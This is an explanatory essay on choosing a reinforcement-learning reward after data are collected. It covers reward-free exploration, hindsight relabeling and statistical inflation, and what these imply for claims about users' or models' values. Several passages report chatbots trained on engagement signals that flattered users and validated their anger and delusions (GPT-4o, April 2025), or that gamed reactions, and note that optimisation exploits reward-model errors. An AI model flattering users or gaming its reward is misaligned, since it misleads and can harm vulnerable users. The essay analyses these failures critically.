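# Choosing the reward after the data is collected: what it does to claims about learned values

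## One log, many possible rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to choose actions that collect as much reward as possible. A reward is a number that rates how good a step or an outcome was. In the textbook case, a designer defines the reward before any data are collected. A chess program gets 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so every game has a score as soon as it ends. In much current work, the data come first. A hospital already has ten years of patient records, or a company has a month of chat sessions, when someone decides what to count as good. Researchers often decide after looking at the records, and sometimes after looking at the results that each possible reward would give.

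The order matters for what anyone may conclude, and it matters most for sentences about what people, or AI models, value.

### Logs, policies and rewards

A log is a fixed record of what happened. When decisions are made in sequence, the log holds states (the situation at each step), actions and outcomes. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) apply these terms to Ash, a mental health chatbot that their company develops. The state is the conversation up to the user's latest message, and the action is the chatbot's next reply. A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions, here a whole conversation. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. For a chatbot, the policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible reply.

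A reward, or reward function, assigns a number to each step or outcome in the log, with higher numbers meaning better. Conversations don't come with one. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation as a decision process that is missing only the reward. The state is the text so far, the action is the next word, and someone has to build the reward from data.

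One log can yield many rewards. Zhu and colleagues trained a model that predicts 39 things a user might do after a given reply, such as voicing an insight, complaining, writing at length or coming back some days later. Any set of weights on those 39 predictions defines a reward, and changing the weights doesn't require retraining the model. A candidate reward is any reward that someone could reasonably compute from the same log.

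### Learning a reward from comparisons

Some candidate rewards are simple counts. Others come from preference learning, which means inferring a reward from choices, comparisons or behaviour. The usual procedure shows a person two answers to the same question, records which one the person likes better, and repeats this many thousands of times. A statistical model then looks for scores that make the recorded choices likely. The standard model dates from 1952 and bears the names of Bradley and Terry:

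P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1, then exp(−1) is about 0.37 and the probability is 1/1.37, or about 0.73, so people should pick A roughly 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, because the formula depends only on the gap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the zero level as arbitrary for each prompt. This is a mild case of the wider problem of identifiability, which is whether even unlimited data of a given kind would determine a single reward.

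A reward model is a network that developers train to predict which of two outputs people would prefer and to score each one. Each label it learns from carries little information. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on chatbot answers. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer, which was correct, longer and hedged, but the label does not record which of these qualities led to the choice. A reward model has to estimate that from many such pairs. According to Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, its single score combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste with the effects of the annotator's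 culture and the interface the annotator used.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a language model to score well under a reward model. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good answers written by people. They then collect comparisons between model-generated answers and fit the reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn high scores, minus a penalty for straying from the model they started with. Without the penalty, training tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) summarises an early version from 2017, in which people compared fragments of trajectories and new comparisons were gathered as the policy changed. A team that works from a finished set of preference labels has only a fixed log and can't gather new comparisons in this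 way.

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a policy would do from data that a different policy produced. Companies and hospitals want this because a live trial of a bad policy is costly and may be unethical. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, call the old policy the logging policy and the new one the target policy. The basic estimate multiplies each logged reward by a ratio, the target policy's probability of taking the logged action divided by the logging policy's probability of taking it, and averages the results. If the old chatbot hedged half the time and the new one would always hedge, every hedged session counts double and every direct session counts zero. The estimate becomes unreliable when the logging policy rarely took the actions that the target policy favors. If the old chatbot had hedged in one session out of a hundred,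 a log of 1,000 sessions would hold about ten useful ones, each with a weight of 100. In a simulation with 10,000 possible recommendations, Douglas and colleagues needed 100,000 records from a logging policy that chose evenly among them to match the accuracy of 1,000 records from one that concentrated on promising items. The ratio does not involve the reward, so an analyst can swap one reward for another and keep the same weights.

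### A thousand chat sessions

Suppose a company records 1,000 chat sessions, each with a different user. In 500 of them, picked at random, the assistant answers directly ("The last train leaves at 11:40"). In the other 500 it hedges ("I believe the last train leaves at 11:40, but do check the timetable"). The log is complete before anyone has said what would count as success. An analyst can compute 20 rewards from it, including thumbs-up, session length, return within a week, complaints, follow-up questions, and the scores that several reward models give to the transcripts. Five of the 20 might look like this.

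| Candidate reward | Direct answers | Hedged answers | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with a thumbs-up | 12% | 9% | Direct |
| Average session length | 8.1 minutes | 9.4 minutes | Hedged |
| Users who return within a week | 34% | 41% | Hedged |
| Average score, one reward model | 1.9 | 1.2 | Direct |
| Average score out of 5, a language model as judge | 3.3 | 3.5 | Hedged |

The analyst chooses the return rate from the list. After hedged answers, 205 of 500 users came back, compared with 170 of 500 after direct ones. If hedging made no difference, a gap at least that large would turn up about 2% of the time in a single test, but the analyst had 20 to choose from. Reasoning that people come back to things they find worthwhile, the analyst writes in the paper's abstract that users value hedged answers. Every number in the paper is correct, but an analyst who had chosen the reward model's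 score could have written, from the same 1,000 sessions, that users value directness.

Published measurements of hedging disagree in much this way. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) put phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers and scored them with five reward models. The models' accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was the hedged one. An older test in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) also found lower scores for hedged statements, which averaged −1.86 against 4.03 for plain ones. But in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) added hedges and stock phrases to 96 answers to questions about images, leaving the claims unchanged, and all three language models used as judges raised their average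 scores, by 0.17 to 0.20 points. Hedging may account for only part of that increase, since the edit also added other padding. Measurements from human users can conflict too. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, described in *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), people were less sure of what the model told them when it hedged in the first person, yet they got more questions right themselves, so whether hedging "worked" depends on which of the two is treated as the reward.

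Specifying "the reward-model score" doesn't help much either, because different reward models score the same answers differently. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same preference data, and they still gave noticeably different scores to identical answers. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), different reward models ranked the same items with an average Kendall's tau of 0.55, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Ties aside, two models agreed on the order of about 78% of pairs on average.

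Behavioural measures can also rank the same policies in opposite orders. In simulated conversations, Zhu and colleagues steered the chatbot's replies towards whatever would draw longer messages from users. The simulated users then wrote about three words more per message, but the predicted chance of their coming back fell by about one percentage point. Steering towards user agreement shortened messages and raised the predicted chance of return. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They found that conversations tended to run much longer after messages expressing romantic interest, so a reward for session length would have ranked those conversations near the top.

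The closest real counterpart to the invented example comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared three of the several user signals in one production log (heart-shaped "Love" reactions, thumbs-up and thumbs-down) by how well each correlated with a user still being active in the second week. Love reactions did best. A rise of ten percentage points in their share was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The team trained a reward model on Love reactions, then trained chatbots using that model alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the most aggressive version drew 28% more Love reactions, but its score on the helpfulness reward model had dropped by 16%. It also said "bye" about four times as often, apparently because people like to leave a heart on a closing message. Unlike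 the analyst with the 1,000 sessions, Han and colleagues report how they picked the signal and tested the result on new traffic.

### Three kinds of claim

Researchers draw three rather different sorts of conclusion from work like this, and the word "better" tends to blur them.

One kind of claim compares policies, such as the claim that hedging gets more users to return within a week than answering directly does. This claim names its reward, so a reader who cares about something else can see that the claim does not address it. Choosing the reward after the data is collected mostly affects the estimated size of the effect, because an analyst who compares the policies under 20 rewards and reports the largest gap will tend to overstate it. Anyone can still check the claim by running both policies on new users and counting who returns.

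A method claim is a claim that one reward, or one way of learning a reward, works better than another. Zhu and colleagues make such a claim when they report that a weighted mix of 26 user behaviours is a better target than predicted return itself, which raised retention in simulated conversations less than half as much. Researchers can choose both the reward under test and the measure for judging it after seeing results. They may try 30 versions of the favoured reward and one of its rival, or settle on the measure after seeing which method scores better on it. Zhu and colleagues screened many weightings on simulated results and passed over the one with the highest predicted retention because it made users write less. That reason is sensible, but it introduces a second measure. A method claim must also hold on other logs, and success on the log that guided the choice is weak evidence that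 it does.

The third kind of claim is about values, such as that these users value hedged answers or, if the log records a language model's own choices, that the model values caution. Here the reward is part of the conclusion rather than a condition, so choosing it after the data is collected means choosing the finding then too. Repeating the experiment may not expose the error. Suppose 1,000 new sessions confirm that people come back more often after hedged answers. The same return rate could result from people trusting an assistant that admits doubt or from the hedge leaving their question unanswered.

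A version of this happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because it flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), training had included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and live tests suggested that users liked the result, though some expert testers felt it was slightly off. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which draws on New York Times reporting, adds that the version had won its test because people returned more often. The policy claim was true, but it was a mistake to infer from it what users valued. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) call for similar caution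 about reward models in general, which they treat as targets for optimisation rather than accurate representations of human values.

### Four views of late choice

Some researchers hold that one dataset can properly be used with any reward, since the recorded events don't depend on how anyone later scores them. Others argue that choosing the reward late inflates findings, because a reward selected as the best of many probably scored well partly by luck. A third group wants researchers to compute every reasonable reward and report all the results, so that readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the choice. Still others argue that behaviour alone cannot establish which reward is right, no matter how much of it researchers record or how early they commit to a reward. A person can hold more than one of these views, particularly if they apply them to different kinds of claim.

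Evidence bears on several of the points on which they disagree. One is how often a conclusion from one log changes when the reward changes. Others are whether a reward chosen for its results keeps working on other data, and whether the reward model that wins a comparison also produces the better assistant when used for training. Where language models do the scoring, prompt wording and model version add further choices, and the size of their effect matters. Another point is whether advance commitment, fresh data or statistical correction can repair claims about values, or only claims about policies and methods.

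## The view that one dataset can serve any reward

The argument for choosing the reward after the data is collected starts from the fact that the choice doesn't change what users did. In the invented log of 1,000 chat sessions, 205 users came back after a hedged answer, and they would have done so whether or not an analyst later decided to count returns.

The view also has a practical motive. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that designers usually arrive at a reward by trial and error, adjusting it until the program behaves as they want. If they have to collect new data for every adjustment, most of the effort goes into relearning the same environment. Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of recommendation systems, whose developers keep changing the balance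 between several conflicting aims. If one well-made dataset were enough for every version of the reward, requiring the reward to be chosen first would mostly waste data. Both papers prove theorems about when one dataset is enough.

### Exploring with no reward

Jin and colleagues consider an environment with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. The learner doesn't know the transition probabilities, which are the chances that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. In the first phase, it explores and records states and actions but sees no rewards. Collection then ends, leaving a log in the sense used so far. In the second phase, the learner receives a reward and has to find a good policy for it from the log alone. An adversary may even choose the reward to make this as hard as possible.

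The procedure has four steps.

1. Learn how to reach every state. For each state and each step of the episode, the algorithm invents a throwaway reward that pays 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise, and runs an existing learning algorithm on it. The best policy for this reward is the one most likely to get there. On arrival the algorithm picks an action at random, so that every action gets a trial.
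2. Collect the log. The algorithm picks one of the policies from step 1 at random, runs it for an episode, records what happens and repeats.
3. Estimate the transitions by counting. If an action led from one state to another in 30 of 100 tries, the estimate is 0.30.
4. Plan. Given a reward, the algorithm computes the best policy for the estimated environment, for example by working backwards from the last step and choosing the best action in each state.

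Only step 4 uses the real reward, so the analyst can repeat it for many other rewards without collecting more data.

If even the best policy reaches a state only once in a million episodes, no log of practical size will show what happens there. Jin and colleagues leave such states out of the analysis, because a reward placed there could hardly change any policy's expected total. For the other states, they prove that the log covers each combination of state and action at least 1/(2SAH) times as often as any policy could reach it. With 100 states (S), ten actions (A) and ten steps (H), that is 1/20,000. This minimum is low, but collecting enough episodes makes up for it.

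The main result rests on a lemma that, with high probability, the estimated environment gives the expected total reward of every policy, under every reward, to within a chosen error ε. The analyst may therefore underrate the best policy by up to ε and overrate the chosen policy by up to ε. Planning may also fall short of the best policy in the estimated environment by up to ε. Together, these errors put the chosen policy's expected total reward within 3ε of the best policy's.

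The words "every reward" carry most of the weight. Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, write the requirement as a single probability. Slightly simplified, it is:

P( for all rewards r: V\*(r) − V(π_r, r) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

V\*(r) is the best expected total that any policy can earn under r, π_r is the policy planned from the log for r, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. Because the phrase "for all rewards" is inside the probability, the log is good enough for all rewards together with probability 1 − δ. If the phrase were outside, the log would be good enough for each reward taken separately with probability 1 − δ, but it would probably be misleading for a few of them. An analyst who tried many rewards and kept the most striking result would tend to pick one of those few.

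This is why Jin and colleagues can allow "adaptively chosen" rewards, each picked after seeing the result of the last. An analyst with such a log can try 20 rewards or 20,000 and publish the most impressive result, and the estimate behind it will still be off by no more than ε. I think this is the best argument for choosing the reward after the data is collected.

 

What inflates a late finding is error in the estimates, and a large, well-spread log keeps that error small for all rewards at once.

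### The price of leaving the reward open

For one reward known in advance, the best algorithms need on the order of SAH²/ε² episodes. Jin and colleagues prove that their method needs about H⁵S²A/ε², and that no method with the same guarantee can succeed with fewer than about S²AH²/ε². Ignoring the powers of H, collecting data that can serve any reward takes about S times as many episodes.

The extra factor arises because the learner has to know more about each action. With one known reward, it only needs to know how good the next state will be on average, which is one number. If an adversary can reward any set of next states, the learner has to estimate the probability of each state separately, which is S numbers. The amount of data needed stays finite, even though there are infinitely many rewards, because two rewards that differ very slightly share a near-best policy. Zhang and colleagues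 use this fact in their own proof, replacing the infinite set of rewards with a fine grid. Kaufmann and colleagues later lowered the powers of H with a more direct method. Their algorithm uses only the visit counts to compute how wrong its estimate could be for any policy and any reward. It explores where that figure is largest and stops when it is small enough. The factor of S remains, but it is now added to the term for the failure probability instead of multiplying it.

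Few analysts want every conceivable reward, and Zhang and colleagues study how much data is needed to serve only N of them. Their algorithm explores without a reward, using only a bonus for trying state-action pairs it has rarely tried. The number of episodes it needs grows with SA times the logarithm of N. The three cases compare as follows for 100 states and 1,000 rewards, leaving out H, ε and constants.

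| What the log must serve | Growth in episodes | S = 100, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward, fixed in advance | SA | 100 × A |
| N rewards, fixed in advance | SA × ln N | about 690 × A |
| Any number of rewards, chosen at any time | S²A | 10,000 × A |

The middle row overstates how much extra data 1,000 rewards require. In the full bound, ln N (6.9 for 1,000 rewards) is added to a second logarithm, which depends on the size of the problem and the failure probability. With ten actions, ten steps, three billion episodes and a 5% chance of failure, that second term is about 34, so going from one reward to 1,000 raises the bound by roughly a fifth. Collecting data separately for each reward would take 1,000 times as much data as for one. The bound runs to billions of episodes partly because it includes a factor of H⁵, which is 100,000 when episodes last ten steps. These are worst-case bounds,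 and real problems may need far less data, but a log of 1,000 chat sessions does not come with this kind of guarantee.

Zhang and colleagues also compared their algorithm with a closely related one that sees the reward while it explores. For a single reward, the two algorithms' bounds have the same leading terms, so knowing the reward early did not improve them.

The guarantee in the middle row requires that the list of N rewards not depend on the log. The proof divides the permitted chance of failure among the N rewards, so the guarantee holds for all of them together, and an analyst may pick any one of them after seeing all the results. It doesn't cover a reward that the analyst thinks of while reading the transcripts.

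Rewards that people measure, instead of computing from the log, pose a further problem for this view. "One point for every session over ten minutes" is an exact rule that anyone can apply to the log without error. A thumbs-up is noisy, because one user gives it to an answer that another user ignores. Jin and colleagues remark that having to learn the reward from such noisy readings is not usually what makes reinforcement learning need so much data. Zhang and colleagues agree for a single reward, which adds only SA unknown numbers to the S²A transition probabilities. But N rewards add SAN unknown numbers, which for large N outnumber the transition probabilities. They prove that the amount of data needed must then grow with ln N, so no finite log can serve an unlimited number of measured rewards. With enough such rewards, some will rank the wrong action first by chance. Zhang and colleagues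 count click rates and viewing times among the measured rewards, and thumbs-up and return visits surely belong with them. Taken literally, the claim that one dataset can serve any reward is therefore true of exact rules over recorded events, but not of most of the 20 candidates in the chat example.

### What the guarantee leaves out

All of this concerns data gathered for coverage, and hardly any hospital or company logs are gathered that way. The chat company's assistant either answered directly or hedged. It never asked the user which station they were leaving from, so no reward, whether chosen before or after the data was collected, can show how well asking would have worked. If doctors always gave a drug to their sickest patients, their records can't show how those patients would have done without it. Logs from a system that was already optimizing some reward are a particular worry. As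 Zhang and colleagues note, an algorithm guided by one task may neglect parts of the environment that matter for another, so a chatbot trained for retention leaves little data wherever retention was poor.

The theorems also assume a finite list of states that the learner visits repeatedly, but conversations almost never repeat. Jin and colleagues leave open how to extend the result to systems that must generalise from one state to similar ones. Kaufmann and colleagues mention a parallel result for a restricted, linear kind of generalisation, but that setting is quite different from a language model's.

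The guarantee covers an adversary's reward as fully as the designer's, so it does not help in choosing which reward to use. Given a reward for session length, the planning step returns a policy that is nearly the best at making sessions long, whether or not long sessions benefit users. This does not weaken a claim about the policy, but the guarantee provides no support for a claim about what users value. A log that supports near-optimal policies for 20 rewards gives no reason to think users care about one of them more than the other 19.

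### Learning from the goal that was reached

Reward-free exploration prepares for a late choice of reward before any data are collected, whereas hindsight relabeling takes data collected for one purpose and rescores them for another. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), the best-known version, gives the example of someone learning hockey who shoots at the net and misses to the right. A standard algorithm would learn almost nothing from the miss. But the same shot would have gone in if the net had been further to the right, so it still shows how to hit that spot.

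"Hindsight Experience Replay" trains a policy that takes a goal as an input alongside the current state. After each episode, the program stores every step with the goal the agent was pursuing. It then stores the same steps again with a goal the agent did reach, and recomputes the reward to match. An off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions chosen by another policy, trains on the mixture. The goal influences what the agent does but not how the environment responds, so the recorded response is just as valid under a different goal.

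In one toy problem, an agent sees a row of bits, flips one at a time, and must match a random target pattern. It gets a reward of −1 at every step until the match is exact. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so an untrained agent will almost never see any other reward. A standard algorithm solved the problem with up to 13 bits on its own and with 50 when relabeling was added.

Andrychowicz and colleagues then moved to a simulated robot arm with three tasks: pushing a box to a spot on a table, sliding a puck to a spot beyond the arm's reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. The arm was rewarded only for success. The standard algorithm solved none of the tasks, but with relabeling it solved all of them almost perfectly. Substitute goals that the same episode reached later worked best, at four or eight per step, while goals drawn at random from the whole of training worked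 worst. On a physical robot, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials, and in five of five after the team retrained it with noise in the position readings.

The program picks this reward after the data is collected, because the data scores well on it, and the arm learns nothing without it. The success rates come from a separate test on new episodes, with goals set before the arm moved.

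### From goals to rewards in general

Reaching a given place is a very simple reward. Li, Pinto and Abbeel (2020), in *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to relabel trajectories with rewards that combine several aims, such as reaching a point while saving energy and avoiding an obstacle. No single state that the agent reached can define such a reward. Their program samples candidate rewards at random and scores the new trajectory on each. For each reward, it ranks the trajectory against recent ones, then relabels it with the reward on which it ranks highest.

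Assigning trajectories to rewards by rank instead of raw score avoids favoring rewards that give almost everything a high score. Suppose a trajectory scores 90 on reward A, where most trajectories score 95, and 40 on reward B, where most score 20. Raw scores would assign it to A, along with nearly every other trajectory. Ranking assigns it to B, where it is better than most and so more useful for training. Li and colleagues report that, on simulated navigation, robot-arm and running tasks, their method produced better final policies than the methods they compared it with, using as few as 20% of the interactions.

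In the same year, Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020) proved in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL* that finding the best possible relabeling and inverse reinforcement learning have the same solution. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an agent's behaviour and infers the reward it was pursuing.

The proof begins with an ideal pairing of trajectories and rewards, in which each reward goes with a given trajectory in proportion to the exponential of the total that the trajectory earns under it. There are two ways to bring real data closer to this ideal. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps the rewards and changes the trajectories. Relabeling keeps the trajectories and changes the rewards. Eysenbach and colleagues wrote down the gap between the real pairing and the ideal one (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) and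 minimised it over the labels. The best probability of giving reward ψ to trajectory τ is

q(ψ | τ) ∝ p(ψ) × exp( R(τ, ψ) − ln Z(ψ) )

where p(ψ) is how common the reward is to begin with, R(τ, ψ) is the trajectory's total under it, and ln Z(ψ) measures roughly how much a good policy could earn under it. Now take an agent that favours high-reward trajectories in the same exponential way, and use Bayes' rule to ask which reward it was pursuing when it produced τ. The answer is the same formula.

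The ln Z term serves the same purpose as ranking does for Li and colleagues. Suppose two rewards are equally common, and a trajectory earns 10 under A and 4 under B, while ln Z is 13 for A and 5 for B. The trajectory falls 3 short of ln Z under A and 1 short under B, so B gets a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or 88%. Without the correction, A would get more than 99%. Hindsight experience replay is a special case in which each reward is minus infinity for ending anywhere except its goal, so all the probability falls on the state where the trajectory ended.

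Eysenbach and colleagues also show that relabeling can't worsen this measure. Keeping every original label is one of the available choices, so the best choice is at least as good as that. When the policy is already optimal, relabeling changes nothing.

This result strongly supports choosing the reward late for training, but it poses a problem for claims about values. The formula is based on the assumption that the agent is good at getting what it wants, so applying it to the hockey shot leads to the conclusion that the player was aiming to the right of the net. We know this is false because the program stored the original goal. The error doesn't harm training, which only needs behaviour that would have served the new goal. But a researcher who applies the same formula to a chat log and reports the answer as what the users wanted needs the true goal, and has no stored goal to check against.

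### When success was luck

The hockey argument depends on the assumption that the same shot would go to the same place again. In *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, Blier and Ollivier (2021) prove that this assumption is what makes relabeling work: learning from relabeled records is correct on average if every action has exactly one outcome in each state and every target is reachable from every starting point. Many simulated robots meet these conditions, which helps explain why the method has done so well on them.

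When chance plays a part, Blier and Ollivier prove that relabeling can overrate an action. They take any finite environment and add one action, which throws the agent into a random state and freezes it there. Relabeling then overrates that action for every goal and from every state in which the agent can still move, because it counts each jump as a good way of reaching wherever the agent landed. In their experiments, the agent learned to jump every time. They connect the error with hindsight bias, people's tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once they know it, which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described in 1975.

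A one-step example shows the size of the effect. An action leads to one of ten states at random, and the goal is also drawn at random from the ten, so the true chance of success is 0.10. Of 1,000 records, 500 keep their original goals, and about 50 of those are successes. The other 500 are relabeled with the state the action reached, so all of them are successes. The estimated success rate is then about 550 out of 1,000, or 0.55.

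An error like that can change what the agent does. Suppose there is also a sure route to the goal that takes eight steps, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 10%. The sure route is worth 0.9⁸, or 0.43. The gamble takes one step and its true value is 0.09, but the value estimated from the relabeled records is about 0.50, so the agent gambles. If the action always landed on the same state, say the third, relabeling would do no harm. Records with the third state as their goal would all be successes and records with any other goal would all be failures, as they should be, and relabeling would never add to the failures.

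In *USHER*, Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022) describe the fault as survivorship bias. If a random event can keep a robot from reaching a goal, relabeling will pick that goal only from episodes in which the event didn't happen, so the robot never learns from the event and takes risks. In one of their simulations, a car trained with plain relabeling ran red lights.

Their correction gives each record a weight:

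W = f(g | s, a) / ( α × f(g | s, a) + (1 − α) × f(g | s′) )

Here f(g | s, a) is the chance that relabeling would pick goal g, given that the agent takes action a in state s, and f(g | s′) is the same chance once the next state s′ is known. The term α is the share of substitute goals that the program draws without looking at the outcome. In the ten-state case, α is 0.5 and f(g | s, a) is 0.1. After a success, f(g | s′) is 1, so the weight is 0.1/0.55, or 0.18. After a failure, f(g | s′) is 0, so the weight is 0.1/0.05, or 2. The 550 successes then count as 100 and the 450 failures as 900, so the estimate returns to 0.10.

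A network has to learn these chances, so the correction is only as accurate as the network. It still helped a simulated robot throw a ball at a target with a 50% chance of wind. The robot succeeded 75% of the time with the correction and 55% without it. On simulated arm tasks without chance events, the corrected method did as well as the plain one. A physical wheeled robot, choosing between a short path that was sometimes blocked and a longer one, reached six goals out of ten with the correction and four out of ten without it, but this is too few trials to prove much. The corrected method needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations. It also assumes that the recorded state contains everything that affects what happens next. The wind violated this assumption because it stayed the same for a whole episode and the robot couldn't observe it. The correction worked anyway, but Schramm and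 colleagues can't guarantee that it always will.

In the earlier *ARCHER* paper, Lanka and Wu (2018) blamed the bias on the policy rather than the environment. They argued that an agent pursuing the substitute goal would probably have acted differently from what the relabeled record shows. They therefore gave relabeled records larger rewards than real ones. This sped up learning on two simulated robot control tasks, though plain relabeling sometimes caught up. But larger rewards do not correct bias from chance. If relabeled successes count double in the ten-state case, the gamble's average reward rises from 0.55 to 1.05. Blier and Ollivier expect little or no bias from chance in settings like simulated robot control, so the faster learning may have had some other cause.

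A biased method may still be more useful than an unbiased one. Blier and Ollivier's unbiased learning methods failed on a simulated pushing task that plain relabeling could solve despite its bias.

Language-model agents would have the same problem. Suppose an agent looking for the cheapest train lands on a page of hotel prices. A developer could relabel the run with the instruction "find hotel prices" and train on it. This works if the agent's last click always leads to that page. But if the page came from a rotating advertisement, the agent learns to click on a spot that will show something else tomorrow. The problem is worse in conversations, where the chance element is a person. A user may cheer up after a joke because of the joke or because a friend has just texted, but the transcript records only the joke. The USHER correction can't rely on hidden information like the friend's text.

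### Is this the same as fitting a hypothesis to the result?

Relabeling clearly resembles hypothesising after the results are known, where a researcher sees an outcome and then writes the paper as though they had predicted it. In both cases, the target is changed to match the outcome. The likeness is exact for the relabeled half of the ten-state records. It would be a mistake to count them as evidence, because they show 100% success however poor the action is.

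Relabeling episodes differs from rewriting a prediction after seeing the result. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained on relabeled episodes, but they reported how often the arm reached goals they had set beforehand. They also kept the original failures in the training data beside the relabeled copies, whereas a researcher who rewrites a prediction usually leaves out the failed one. And where actions have fixed outcomes, "this sequence of movements puts the box there" is true whatever goal the arm was given.

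The correction depends on knowing how the reward was chosen. A program relabels by a known rule, so Schramm and colleagues could calculate how likely each substitute goal was and weight the records to match. An analyst who reads through 20 results and settles on the return rate follows no written rule. Without knowing which reward the analyst would have chosen if the results had been different, we can't calculate a weight.

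Fresh data also matter because a robot that overrates a gamble keeps acting, and its failures show up in the next test, even if they don't cure the bias. An analyst working from a fixed log has no next test. The analyst might choose return rate as the reward because hedged answers did well on it, then cite the same 1,000 sessions as proof that users value hedging. None of the results on exploration or relabeling justifies using the same sessions both to choose the reward and to support that claim.

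## The view that a late choice of reward inflates findings

An analyst with a large, well-spread log can safely try many rewards because the error in every estimate is small. A thousand chat sessions are too few for this, and so are the samples in most psychology experiments. While trying to explain why so many published findings failed to replicate, psychologists worked out how choosing a measure late can affect results. Their argument applies almost unchanged to rewards, because a reward computed from a log is an outcome measure.

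### The song that made people younger

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, ran a real experiment that supported an impossible conclusion. Twenty undergraduates listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track, then gave their dates of birth. When the researchers adjusted for fathers' ages, the students who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.040). A p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if only luck is at work, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

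Simmons and colleagues then reported everything they had done. They had tested 34 students, including a third group that listened to a children's song. They had checked the results after about every ten students, with no plan for when to stop. They had also asked the students other questions, including how old they felt, their political views, their mothers' ages and whether they would take an early-bird special. Without the adjustment for father's age, the p-value was 0.33.

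Simmons and colleagues call choices like these researcher degrees of freedom. The choices are often reasonable. In about 30 articles from one journal, they found researchers discarding reaction times as "too fast" below 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, and none of these cut-offs is wrong. Lonsdorf, in *Researcher degrees of freedom*, notes that the term is not in itself an accusation, because theory often leaves several options equally justifiable.

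Simmons and colleagues generated 15,000 sets of random numbers with no effect in them, analysed each set in several ways, and counted how often at least one analysis came out significant. A single test chosen in advance would come out significant 5% of the time.

| What the researcher is free to do | False positives |
|---|---|
| Test two outcomes (correlated at 0.5) and their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 people per group if the first 20 show nothing | 7.7% |
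| Adjust for gender, or look for an effect that differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and drop one if that helps | 12.6% |
| The first two together | 14.4% |
| The first three together | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Choosing between rewards corresponds to the top row. The second row doesn't apply because an analyst with a finished log can't recruit more people. Most logs offer far more than two outcomes, which is one reason Simmons and colleagues think their figures may be too low. Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, compiled and simulated 12 strategies for turning a non-significant result into a significant one.

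### Twenty rewards and nothing to find

Suppose hedging has no effect on anything in the 1,000 chat sessions, and the 20 candidate rewards are independent. Each test then has a 95% chance of correctly giving a non-significant result. The chance that all 20 do so is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the analyst has a 64% chance of at least one significant result. With 100 rewards, that chance is over 99%.

In a single test, luck would produce the analyst's gap in return rates about 2% of the time. With 20 independent rewards, there is about a 36% chance that luck would produce a gap that unlikely in at least one of them.

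Luck also affects the size of the finding. To compare minutes, percentages and scores, statisticians divide each difference between the groups by the standard deviation of the individual sessions, which gives a standardised difference. With 500 sessions in each group, its standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is √(1/500 + 1/500), or 0.063. To be significant, a difference has to be at least 1.96 times the standard error, or 0.124. Even if hedging does nothing, the largest of the 20 differences in its favour will average about 0.12. If the analyst would also have reported that users value directness, the largest difference in either direction will average about 0.14. The standardised difference in return rates is 0.145, roughly what chance alone would produce when an analyst picks the largest of 20 differences.

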